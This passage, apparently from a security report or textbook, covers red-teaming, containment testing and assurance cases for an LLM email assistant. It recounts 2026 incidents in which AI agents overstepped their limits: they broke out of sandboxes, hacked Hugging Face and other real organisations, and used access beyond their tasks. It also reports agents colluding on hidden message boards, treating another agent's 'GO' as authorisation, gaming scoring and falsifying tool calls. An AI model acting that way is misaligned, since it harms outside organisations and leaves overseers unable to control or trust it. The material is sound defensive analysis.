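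Ozment and Schechter (2006) were more hopeful in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. Reports of flaws in the oldest code became rarer, which meant the code was improving with age. But the flaws present when the study began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

OpenBSD was easier to fix than language models are, because most of its code stayed the same throughout those years and a programmer could usually repair a flaw by changing a few lines. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and each new model may have weaknesses that the last one did not. Retraining also changes a model in ways that nobody can inspect line by line, so it may undo an earlier repair.

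The collection of known attacks does last. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on its new models to make sure that those jailbreaks still fail. This protects users from attackers who copy old attacks, and there are probably many of them. Rerunning known attacks cannot show how many unknown ones remain.

So far there is little sign that red teams will run out of flaws to find. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that as it put more computing into self-play, it found new threats that could break its existing models. New abilities also create new places to attack, as happened when agents began to work from screenshots.

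In its account of the Atlas loop, OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Wallace and colleagues reported much better results seven months later, but still describe robustness as far from solved. Schneier writes that prevention is impossible in general, but that blocking attacks in specific cases is getting much better.

The parts company can use another method from ecology to estimate how many types of failure its assistant has. Two testers attack the same version separately, and the company compares their lists. If one finds eight types of failure, the other finds six, and four types are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. Together they have found ten, so perhaps two are left, and the ten are well worth repairing. If only one type were on both lists, the estimate would be 48. The testers would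 have found only 13 of those, and the company should think about a different design before starting 13 separate repairs.

The method assumes that every type is equally easy to find. In practice both testers tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### Making attacks unprofitable

Supporters of continuous red-teaming can reasonably reply that an endless supply of attacks is tolerable if finding one costs the attacker more than it brings in. OpenAI, like Microsoft's red team, aims to keep raising the cost of an attack.

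Suppose a successful attack on the email assistant is worth $5,000 to a fraudster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the expected profit per attempt is

5,000 × p − c.

GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time. At that rate, the fraudster makes money as long as an attempt costs less than $188. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, the limit is $10.50. These rates come from OpenAI's tests and may be quite wrong for this assistant. But an email costs almost nothing, so even an eighteenfold improvement leaves the attack profitable.

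The improvement helps much more when something else limits the number of attempts. Suppose the company blocks any sender after five suspicious messages. At Sol's rate, five independent attempts have a 17% chance of at least one success, and a sender account that the assistant will answer is worth about $870 to the fraudster. At Astra's rate, it is worth about $50. If taking over a supplier's mailbox costs a few hundred dollars, the better model and the limit together make the crime unprofitable, which neither would do alone.

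The fraudster may also have more than one target. If thousands of companies use the same assistant, the fraudster can recover the cost of a month spent developing an attack by using it against all of them. Attacks may become cheaper to develop, too. GPT-5.5, a commercial product, did better than the human participants when it had repeated access to its target. Criminals can use ordinary models as they improve, although suppliers try to stop them.

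Raising the attacker's cost therefore strongly supports the company's "rare" claims, as long as the company keeps up as attackers improve. It cannot support a "never" claim, because some attackers do not care about profit.

### Choosing a repair for the email assistant

In one finding from the parts company's test, a tester writing from a customer's mailbox got the assistant to put another customer's discount in a draft reply. The employee who reviewed the draft didn't notice and approved it.

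The attack worked only because the model followed instructions in an email, the assistant could read every customer's prices while answering one customer, and the employee missed the problem. The company can try to fix any of these, and its choice determines whether it stops only this email or every email that works the same way.

Filtering is the quickest repair. The company could buy a detector that scans incoming email for hidden instructions, or have software search each draft for discounts that belong to other customers. Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra protection, and that none succeeded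 once Anthropic added one layer that scans incoming content and another that blocks dangerous actions.

A detector still only estimates whether a text is malicious, and adaptive attackers have evaded such detectors many times. Searching outgoing drafts is more predictable because ordinary software does it, but the search catches only the forms of a discount that somebody thought to list. A rule that searches for "15%" would miss "fifteen per cent", as well as two prices from which the customer could work out the discount.

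Retraining would address the model's mistake. The parts company cannot retrain a model it rents, so it would report the attack to the supplier and wait for the next version. That version might resist this email and many like it, but some similar emails would still work, and the company would have to find out which.

Meanwhile, the company can change its own instructions to the model. OpenAI tested how much instructions help in realistic office tasks, where its models sometimes caused harm without any attacker. A written policy about when to ask for confirmation reduced harmful outcomes with Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unintended disclosure of data from 14.1% to 8.8%. With Astra, which already made fewer mistakes, the disclosure rate barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. Instructions take little effort to change and are worth improving, but they depend on the same model that the attacker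 is trying to mislead.

The company can instead remove a capability. If the assistant's account cannot open any price list, no email can make it read one. The drawback is that employees must then answer questions about prices themselves. The company also has to remove every other route to the information. Old emails in the inbox, which the assistant can search, probably quote many customers' discounts. Anthropic missed a comparable route in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. VentureBeat reports that researchers at PromptArmor got confidential files out through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox allowed.

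A redesign can keep most of the usefulness by limiting the model to the email sender's privileges. Before the model sees the email, ordinary software matches the sender to a customer account and supplies only that customer's prices and past correspondence. TechRepublic recommends a similar check, in which application code compares every tool call with what the authenticated user is allowed to do. CaMeL's policies could enforce the same rule.

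The software must verify the sender and withhold prices when it can't. A criminal who has taken over a customer's mailbox could still learn that customer's discount from the software, but could already have learned it from the old emails in the mailbox.

| Repair | What it does about this finding | What can still go wrong | Closes the whole class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks the tester's email and others that resemble it | A new wording gets past the detector, or a discount appears in an unlisted form | No |
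| Retrain or change the instructions | Makes the model less likely to obey such emails | A different attack works, or a later model brings the weakness back | No |
| Remove access to prices | Leaves the assistant with no discount to disclose | Somebody overlooks a copy of the prices | Yes, if no copy remains |
| Redesign the lookup | Gives the model only the sender's own prices | The software matches an email to the wrong account | Yes, if the matching is correct |

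The company should remove access to the price lists and old correspondence the same day, since that takes only a change of permissions. It can restore part of that access when the new lookup is ready. The filter is still useful against other attacks, and the company should tell the supplier about the finding whatever else it does. It should also add the tester's email, and some variations of it, to the set of attacks it reruns after every change.

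Most of the other findings have no such repair. The testers' most common result was a false delivery date, and the assistant cannot answer customers without handling delivery dates. A filter cannot detect a false date unless it has the correct one to compare it with. If the date comes from the company's own schedule, software can insert it directly and the model can write the rest of the reply. If it comes from a supplier's email, the company can attach the original message, keep testing, and move to a more robust model when one becomes available.

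## Testing the containment

Two of the parts company's repairs would close a whole class of attacks, but only if certain conditions hold, such as that no copy of the prices remains within the assistant's reach. All containment depends on such conditions, which can turn out to be false. In 2026 several leading AI developers discovered that agents they believed they had isolated could reach the internet.

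### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. To see the models' full abilities, it had switched off the safeguards that protect its products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox.

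From 8 July, agents reached the public internet through previously unknown flaws in the package store. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about the test, and they broke in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services, with credentials they had found exposed online. By 19 July they had administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI.

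METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so the account of OpenAI's earlier warnings and repairs comes from OpenAI alone.

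In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the package store on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that the agents shared and blocked the vulnerable paths it had found. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent got through to the internet.

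Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then blocked the test, removed the package store from the environment, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training to strengthen its security. Despite these changes, agents got out of a sandbox again in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

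### One setup error, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The runs took place in an environment operated by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

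In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incidents happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

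Other developers had incidents in the same environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited a real website there. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. Cyber Daily reported that Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same fault. The three disclosures are therefore evidence of one faulty setup that several customers trusted, rather than three independent failures.

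Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the problem was hard to notice because it appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone waiting for an agent to reveal the open connection would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A tester inside the environment could have found the connection by trying to open a public web page.

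An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks similar, but the agents did not break through any boundary. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* points out that going beyond a task's scope and escaping a sandbox are different problems. AISI's agents used access they already had, so the fix is to give them less access.

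### Repairing a boundary and retraining a model

When an attacker breaches a boundary, somebody can usually find and repair the defect, but a successful prompt injection reveals a tendency of the model that retraining only weakens. In the Irregular incidents, one of Anthropic's older models kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. A closed connection would have prevented any model from reaching the target, whatever its tendencies.

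Changes to a model's behaviour leave more to chance. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If one agent in 100 would otherwise do so, a hundredfold improvement would reduce the expected number in a test with 20,000 agents from 200 to two, and either could tell the others how it got out.

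OpenAI's package store fits the contrast less well. Engineers could identify each flaw and report it to the store's developer, but agents found a new way out less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. More flaws emerged over the next two weeks, and the September escape happened after a much larger effort to strengthen the sandboxes. This is the "penetrate and patch" approach that Schell criticised, and each new model may be better at finding the flaws that remain.

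Agents built the first message board by writing files with the ordinary permissions they had for installing software. METR points out that the store was not designed to stop its users from communicating, so the agents could have left each other notes even if programmers had fixed every bug in it.

OpenAI could eventually remove the store, though, so that no agent could exploit it, whereas a developer cannot remove a language model's ability to follow instructions in the text it reads. The contrast therefore holds best when a boundary is simple enough to check in full, as Anderson required of the reference monitor, and weakens as the boundary becomes more complicated. For the parts company, this favours an account that lacks a permission over a complex program that inspects each request.

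### How to test a boundary

The company should start by assuming that the model is hostile. Its test plan already has a tester take the model's place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) goes further for organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models. It recommends having the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox.

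The parts company could likewise ask a capable model to look for ways around the controls in its test copy. The other steps depend less on how inventive the attacker is.

The company should list every route out of the containment, including indirect routes through anything the assistant can reach. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a service that did. Besides sending email, the assistant might be able to create calendar invitations that the mail server delivers to outsiders, set up automatic forwarding, or save files in a folder that a supplier can open.

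The list should include routes between sessions. The company processes each email separately so that one cannot distort the summary of another. This protection fails if the assistant can name a folder while handling one email and read that name while handling the next. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board this way, by putting messages in directory names.

**The parts company should compare the deployed configuration with the design.** It should read the assistant's actual permissions from the mail and file servers instead of relying on the project's documents. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. If a supplier runs part of the system, the two companies should agree in writing who controls each connection, and the parts company should still check the connections itself. A sentence in the prompt can't replace these checks. Claude had been told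 that it had no internet access, which encouraged it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

A tester should check each rule directly by using the assistant's account to make one request that the rule permits and several that it forbids. The permitted request shows that the server is running, since the forbidden requests would also fail if it were down.

| Rule | Should succeed | Should fail | Cases that designers may overlook |
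|---|---|---|---|
| Never open files in the personnel or contracts folders | Open a delivery schedule | Open a file in each forbidden folder | A shortcut to the folder, an old copy elsewhere, or a search preview that displays the file's text |
| Never send an email outside the company without approval of that exact email | Send an approved email | Send an unapproved one | Text or recipients changed after approval, or an internal mailing list that includes a supplier |
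| Never permanently delete a message | Move a message to another folder | Delete a message permanently | Emptying the deleted-items folder, or moving a message to a folder that the server clears every month |

The tester should also switch off the approval software and confirm that the mail server then holds outgoing emails instead of releasing them.

If the mail server offers the assistant's account 40 operations, a tester can try all of them in a day, whereas nobody can try every prompt. The company also learns more from these tests than it would from 40 failed prompt injections, because ordinary software that refuses a request based on the folder's name will keep refusing it as long as nobody changes the configuration.

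**The tests need repeating after every change.** OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Because the direct tests take little effort, the company can have a script run them every night. Changes outside the company can also open gaps. Irregular now wants to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching web address since the last one. Similarly, a supplier in the parts company's trusted directory might let its domain lapse, and a fraudster could buy it.

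A repair after a breach also has to remove whatever the intruder left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. If someone breaks into the parts company's assistant, the company should replace every credential the assistant could reach.

Blocked requests are worth monitoring because, even though the control worked, they may be a sign that somebody is looking for a way through. The three failed attempts on 6 July came about a day and a half before an agent succeeded. Irregular finds such signs hard to interpret, because its tests ask agents to attack things and most monitoring tools flag these legitimate attacks too. They are easier to interpret at the parts company, where the assistant never has a good reason to open the personnel folder, so even one blocked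 request to open it is reason enough for a phone call.

The record of these attempts should come from the file and mail servers, where the agent cannot alter it. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples METR saw were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed better-hidden cases.

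OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, which reads its models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

### What formal verification adds

Direct tests can cover a simple rule almost completely, but they only sample the behaviour of a program that handles complicated input, such as one that opens attachments. Formal verification can cover every input within stated limits. Engineers define a property of the program mathematically, and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the code has it.

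Formal verification used to take too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In the project it describes, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Ordinary software checks these proofs, so there is no need to trust the language model that wrote them. But people still have to decide whether the property proved is the one they need.

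One of the results is about certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run as a single thread. Testing could not establish this for so many inputs. The proof does not cover larger inputs or other programs that use the library, and it does not rule out other kinds of failure, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

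Proofs could have ruled out some of the flaws that agents exploited in OpenAI's package store. They would not have prevented the Irregular incidents, because a verified firewall still passes traffic that its configuration allows. They also would not have prevented the first message board, because the store was working as its designers intended. Similarly, the proof behind Randori could not protect a user who asked the agent to follow a file that an attacker had replaced.

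The parts company cannot verify its whole mail server, but it could make one small program the only route for outgoing email. The program would check each email against a record of approvals and reject it unless the text, recipients and attachments all matched exactly. Engineers could try to prove that no email gets through without such a match.

The company would still need direct tests to confirm that no email can bypass the program and that only employees can add to the record. A proof about the program also cannot show that an employee was right to approve an email.

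### Testing human approval

Software enforces one part of the approval rule, and the other part depends on a person's attention, so the company should test them separately. The main software test is whether anyone other than an authorised employee can give approval. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A tester using the assistant's account should try to add an approval to the record, answer an approval request in an employee's name, and edit an email after someone has approved it. The tester should also check that the approval screen shows everything the recipient will receive, including attachments and hidden text.

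To test employees' attention, the company planned to put 20 harmful drafts among a normal day's replies. If employees catch 18, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few drafts the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Even if they catch all 20, the upper bound on the share they miss is 14%. At that rate, an attacker who gets ten harmful drafts in front of them has a 78% chance that at least one goes out. The test can therefore support a claim that harmful approvals are rare, but not that they never happen.

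Twenty harmful drafts in a day may also make employees unusually alert, because finding a few will prompt them to look for more. After the first test, the company could add one or two harmful drafts a week for several months, which would be more realistic and provide more data. The mail server must hold these drafts even if an employee approves them. The company should also count how many ordinary drafts employees reject, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

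Attackers may pressure the human approver. In AISI's most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to urge the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, which shows that human review can stop a determined agent. But this is a single case, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Some of the company's test drafts should therefore come with an angry message from an invented customer who has been waiting all day for a reply.

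The people who respond to alarms need testing as well. OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue after identifying what the agents were doing. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

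The parts company can rehearse this by having a tester request a personnel file through the assistant's account on an ordinary afternoon, then timing how long it takes someone to suspend the account. If the alert is still unread the next morning, the company should have software suspend the account automatically after any such request and let an employee decide when to restore it.

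## Writing the assurance case and deciding whether to deploy

The parts company has attacked its email assistant, repaired it and tested its containment. Someone now has to decide whether the assistant may handle real customers' email. An assurance case puts the reasons for that decision in writing. According to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), an assurance case applies to a particular context and environment. A case for an assistant that answers questions about deliveries therefore does not support using the same assistant in the payroll office.

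Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". It has to be comprehensible because the person deciding whether to deploy is often not an engineer.

### The parts of a case

Take the claim that the assistant never opens a file in the contracts folder. A complete entry for it has five parts:

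- The claim names the outcome and the system: this assistant, with this account, never opens a file in that folder.
- The argument explains why the claim should hold. The account has no permission for the folder, and the file server checks every request.
- The evidence is the list of permissions on the server and the record of test requests that the server refused.
- The assumptions are what has to be true for the evidence to count, such as that no copies of the contracts exist elsewhere.
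- The doubts are specific ways in which the claim could be false. A search preview might display a contract's text without opening the file.

Safety engineers call such doubts "defeaters". The writer either answers each one or lists it as open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, which includes a negative view of the case alongside the positive one, so that somebody has to look for reasons to reject the case.

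### Which evidence supports which claim

A "never" claim needs evidence about how a mechanism works: its design, its configuration, a direct test of each rule, and a formal proof where one is feasible. A "rare" claim can rest on attack results and monitoring. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) makes a similar distinction among three kinds of claim. An exact claim covers every run of a system. A risk claim puts an upper limit on how often a failure happens under stated conditions of use. A test-suite claim reports only what happened in named tests, and Huang does not count it as compliance.

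Huang applied these categories to 456 recorded runs of an agent that handled customer service for a phone company. One rule barred the agent from restoring a line after the line's records showed that the contract had ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome, not the steps the agent took.

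Huang then replayed the forbidden calls through a gate, which is software that checks each call before it runs. The gate rejected all 30. The company could claim that the agent never breaks this rule if every relevant call goes through the gate and the gate has the right records, but the claim is still false for the agent without the gate.

A gate can only block actions. It can stop the email assistant from sending an unapproved message, but it cannot make the assistant forward a safety complaint.

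The wording of a claim also matters. Another of Huang's rules required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent obeyed it in all 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked, told the customer that plenty of data was left, and sold more anyway.

Approval rules can fail in a similar way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked definitions of security, compares approving a tool with approving an exact call. If an employee approves one use of the "send" tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval before the legitimate reply is sent. Approving the exact call prevents this, which is why the parts company's rule refers to "that exact email".

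### A published example

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives AI developers five steps for judging safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence, including red-team results, and have outsiders either produce it or assess it.
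4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The institute's researchers helped turn this outline into a full argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.

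A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer feeds that time into a model of how attackers behave. Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 requests and makes ten a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice needs 60 days for the same chance of success, and many will give up first. The estimated annual harm is

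attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The developer calculates this with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

Red-teaming continues after launch, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden discovery of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because each attacker still needed weeks of help from the assistant.

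The case uses red-teaming well because it specifies what the results have to show. The testers must be more skilled than the novices they represent, earn large payments for success, and own no shares in the developer. But several important claims are supported only by expert judgement, including that the test requests represent real ones and that the model's assumptions are cautious. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

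They also say that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The parts company has this problem. One email can leak a contract, so a promise to fix the leak within a month would be useless.

Researchers have not settled on a better standard since. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) argues that alignment researchers' work on safety cases has significant limitations, even where it draws on established safety engineering.

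### A short case for the email assistant

The parts company's main claim could be "The assistant is secure enough to summarise customers' emails and draft replies to them until 30 June 2027." The table lists six narrower claims that support it, with invented results.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It never opens files in the personnel or contracts folders | Its account lacks permission | Server settings, and nightly requests that the server refuses | No copies exist within its reach | An employee may save a contract in a shared folder |
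| 2. It never sends an email outside the company without approval of that exact email | The mail server releases only emails that match an approval record | Code review, and direct tests that include edits after approval | Only employees can add approvals | An employee may approve a harmful email |
| 3. It never permanently deletes a message | Its account cannot delete | Direct tests of all 40 mail operations | The server does not clear any folder it can move messages to | A server update may add an operation |
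| 4. It never receives one customer's prices while answering another | Software supplies only the sender's own records | Code review, tests from several accounts, and a search for old copies | The software identifies senders correctly | A criminal may control a customer's mailbox |
| 5. At most 1% of malicious emails put something harmful in a draft | The model resists most attacks | 300 different attacks after the repairs, none successful | Attackers resemble the testers | A better attacker may find something new |
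| 6. At most one ordinary email in 1,000 gets a misleading summary | The model summarises ordinary email reliably | 3,000 checked summaries, none misleading | Future email resembles the sample | Unusual emails may be harder |

Claims 1 to 4 depend on mechanisms and would hold even if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote. Claims 5 and 6 are inferred from samples, so the assurance case needs to state their statistical limits and assumptions.

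Claim 2 still covers only email that leaves the company. The company should extend the approval rule to internal email before launch because of the risk of internal fraud.

A weaker case for the same assistant might read:

> An independent firm red-teamed the assistant for two weeks. It found eight weaknesses, and we fixed them all. Its final 300 attacks failed. The assistant is therefore secure.

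Every sentence but the last could be true. But "secure" doesn't specify an outcome, so a reader cannot tell whether the assistant is able to open the contracts folder. The 300 failed attacks support an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of attacks like the ones the firm tried, but they don't support "never". The statement also omits when its conclusion expires and whether the company fixed the weaknesses by removing access or only by changing the prompt.

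### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the company adds three filters for malicious email, each of which stops 99% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Filters rarely fail independently, though, because an attack that is hard for one to recognise is often hard for the others too.

Suppose one attack in a thousand defeats all three filters. Each filter still lets through 10,000 out of a million different attacks, but 1,000 of those are now the same for every filter, so about 1,000 attacks get through instead of one. A fourth filter with the same weakness would stop none of those 1,000, and an attacker who finds one of them gets past every filter.

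In Huang's phone-company data, two detectors of bad runs flagged 161 of the same runs, whereas independent detectors with the same flagging rates would have shared about 93. The overlap was larger because Huang had trained one detector on the other's outputs. Two commercial filters may overlap for a similar reason if their suppliers trained them on the same public collections of attacks.

The parts company should therefore send its test attacks through all the layers together and count how many get through. It could not confirm a rate of one in a million this way, since that would take about three million attempts with none getting through. Anyone who quotes such a rate has almost certainly multiplied the failure rates of the separate layers, and the result is reliable only if the layers fail independently.

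Layers are more likely to fail independently when they work in different ways. A permission check does not read the email, so wording that fools a filter does not affect the check. Employees who review drafts are less independent of the model than they seem, because the same plausible lie can fool both.

Adding risks does not require that assumption. If three kinds of failure have upper limits of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them happens is at most 2%, however they are related. Huang points out that the uncertainty also adds up, so if the company has 95% confidence in each limit, it can have at least 85% confidence in the 2% limit.

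### Who accepts the remaining risk

David C writes that the people who own the residual risk of prompt injection need to know about it. At the parts company, the finance director decides on the launch and should sign for that risk by name.

Suppose the company expects 200 malicious emails a year, the model puts something harmful in a draft for at most 1% of them, and each harmful email that goes out costs $5,000. If employees miss 10% of harmful drafts, the expected loss is at most $1,000 a year. This assumes that harmful drafts from real attacks are as easy to spot as those from the tests. If employees caught none of them, the expected loss would be at most $10,000. If the director would accept that loss, the decision does not depend on how alert the employees are. If the director would accept only $1,000, the company needs better evidence of how often employees catch harmful drafts before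 it deploys the model.

The director also has to understand the case. Barrett and colleagues worry that, because of deadlines and AI-written documents, a good safety case is now weaker evidence that whoever produced it understands the system. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding, supported by evidence that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Decision-makers would also state what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

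A small company can use a simpler check. Before the finance director signs, the testers could ask the director what would happen if a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox, and which claims in the assurance case would fail if someone copied the contracts to a shared folder. If the director cannot answer, they should postpone the decision.

Some of the losses would fall on customers, who have not agreed to take the risk. The company could promise to refund any customer who pays a fraudulent invoice sent from its account, so that the company bears the cost of the risk it accepts.

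The director can also approve part of the plan. If claim 5 looks weak, the company could launch the summaries and leave employees to write the replies. The approval should have an end date and lapse early if something important changes.

### When to test again

The company's test plan already calls for repeating the tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or policies. Huang also describes the environment, such as the users, as part of a deployed agent, so changes there matter too. Which claims need to be re-examined depends on what changed.

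| Change | Claims most in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | 5 and 6 | Old attacks, new attacks adapted to the change, and a sample of summaries |
| New tool | 1 to 4, then 5 | The list of routes out, direct tests, then attacks |
| New data source | 1, 4 and 5 | A search for confidential copies, and attacks placed in the new source |
| New permissions, mail server or approval software | 1 to 4 | All direct tests, the same day |
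| A newly published attack | 5 | That attack and variations of it, on the test copy |
| A blocked request for a forbidden file | 1 and 5 | An investigation of the email that led to it |

Most of the evidence for claims 1 to 4 still applies when the model changes, because those claims don't depend on the model's behaviour. This saves a lot of work when suppliers release models every few months. The evidence is less likely to still apply if the boundary is complicated, because a more capable model might find a flaw in the boundary, as agents did in OpenAI's package store in 2026.

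A company that rents a model may not notice when the developer changes it. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also recommends that they offer early access and fixed versions, so that customers can run their own tests before they switch.

Monitoring supplies evidence between tests. ETSI requires the organisation running a system to log the actions of the system and its users, and recommends that developers keep a record of every change to the prompt. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output where needed, and its use of tools, and watching for failed tool calls.

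The parts company should also log each approval with the exact text approved, and log the model and prompt versions that produced each draft. These logs will contain confidential email, so the assistant's account should have no access to them.

The case should state what happens when monitoring contradicts it. If the assistant breaks a "never" claim, software should suspend its account at once. If employees find three misleading summaries in a weekly sample of 500, the rate is probably above the limit in claim 6, and the company should stop relying on the summaries until someone finds out why.

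### Questions for a vendor with a red-team report

A vendor may offer a red-team report in place of an assurance case. The parts company can learn more from it by asking:

- Did the testers attack the product we are buying, or only the model inside it? Which version?
- What did they know, how long did they have, and did they adapt their attacks to the defences?
- What counted as a success, how many attempts did each attack get, and who judged the results?
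- Which attacks worked, and did you fix them by retraining, filtering or removing access?
- If an attacker controls everything the model writes, what can the product still not do, and what enforces that?
- If you combine the success rates of several filters, did you measure them together?
- Which changes will you tell us about in advance, and can we keep the old version while we test?

The question about an attacker who controls the model's output is the most useful. A vendor that can answer it has thought about containment, but one that cites its attack success rate instead may have no containment. Srivastava and colleagues note that this rate depends on the test session and that auditors may be unable to reproduce it, so a buyer should ask for results from several sessions.

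David C advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors that understand how their product reduces the risk. ETSI requires developers to tell the organisations running their systems about threats the developers cannot resolve, and recommends that developers share their test findings.

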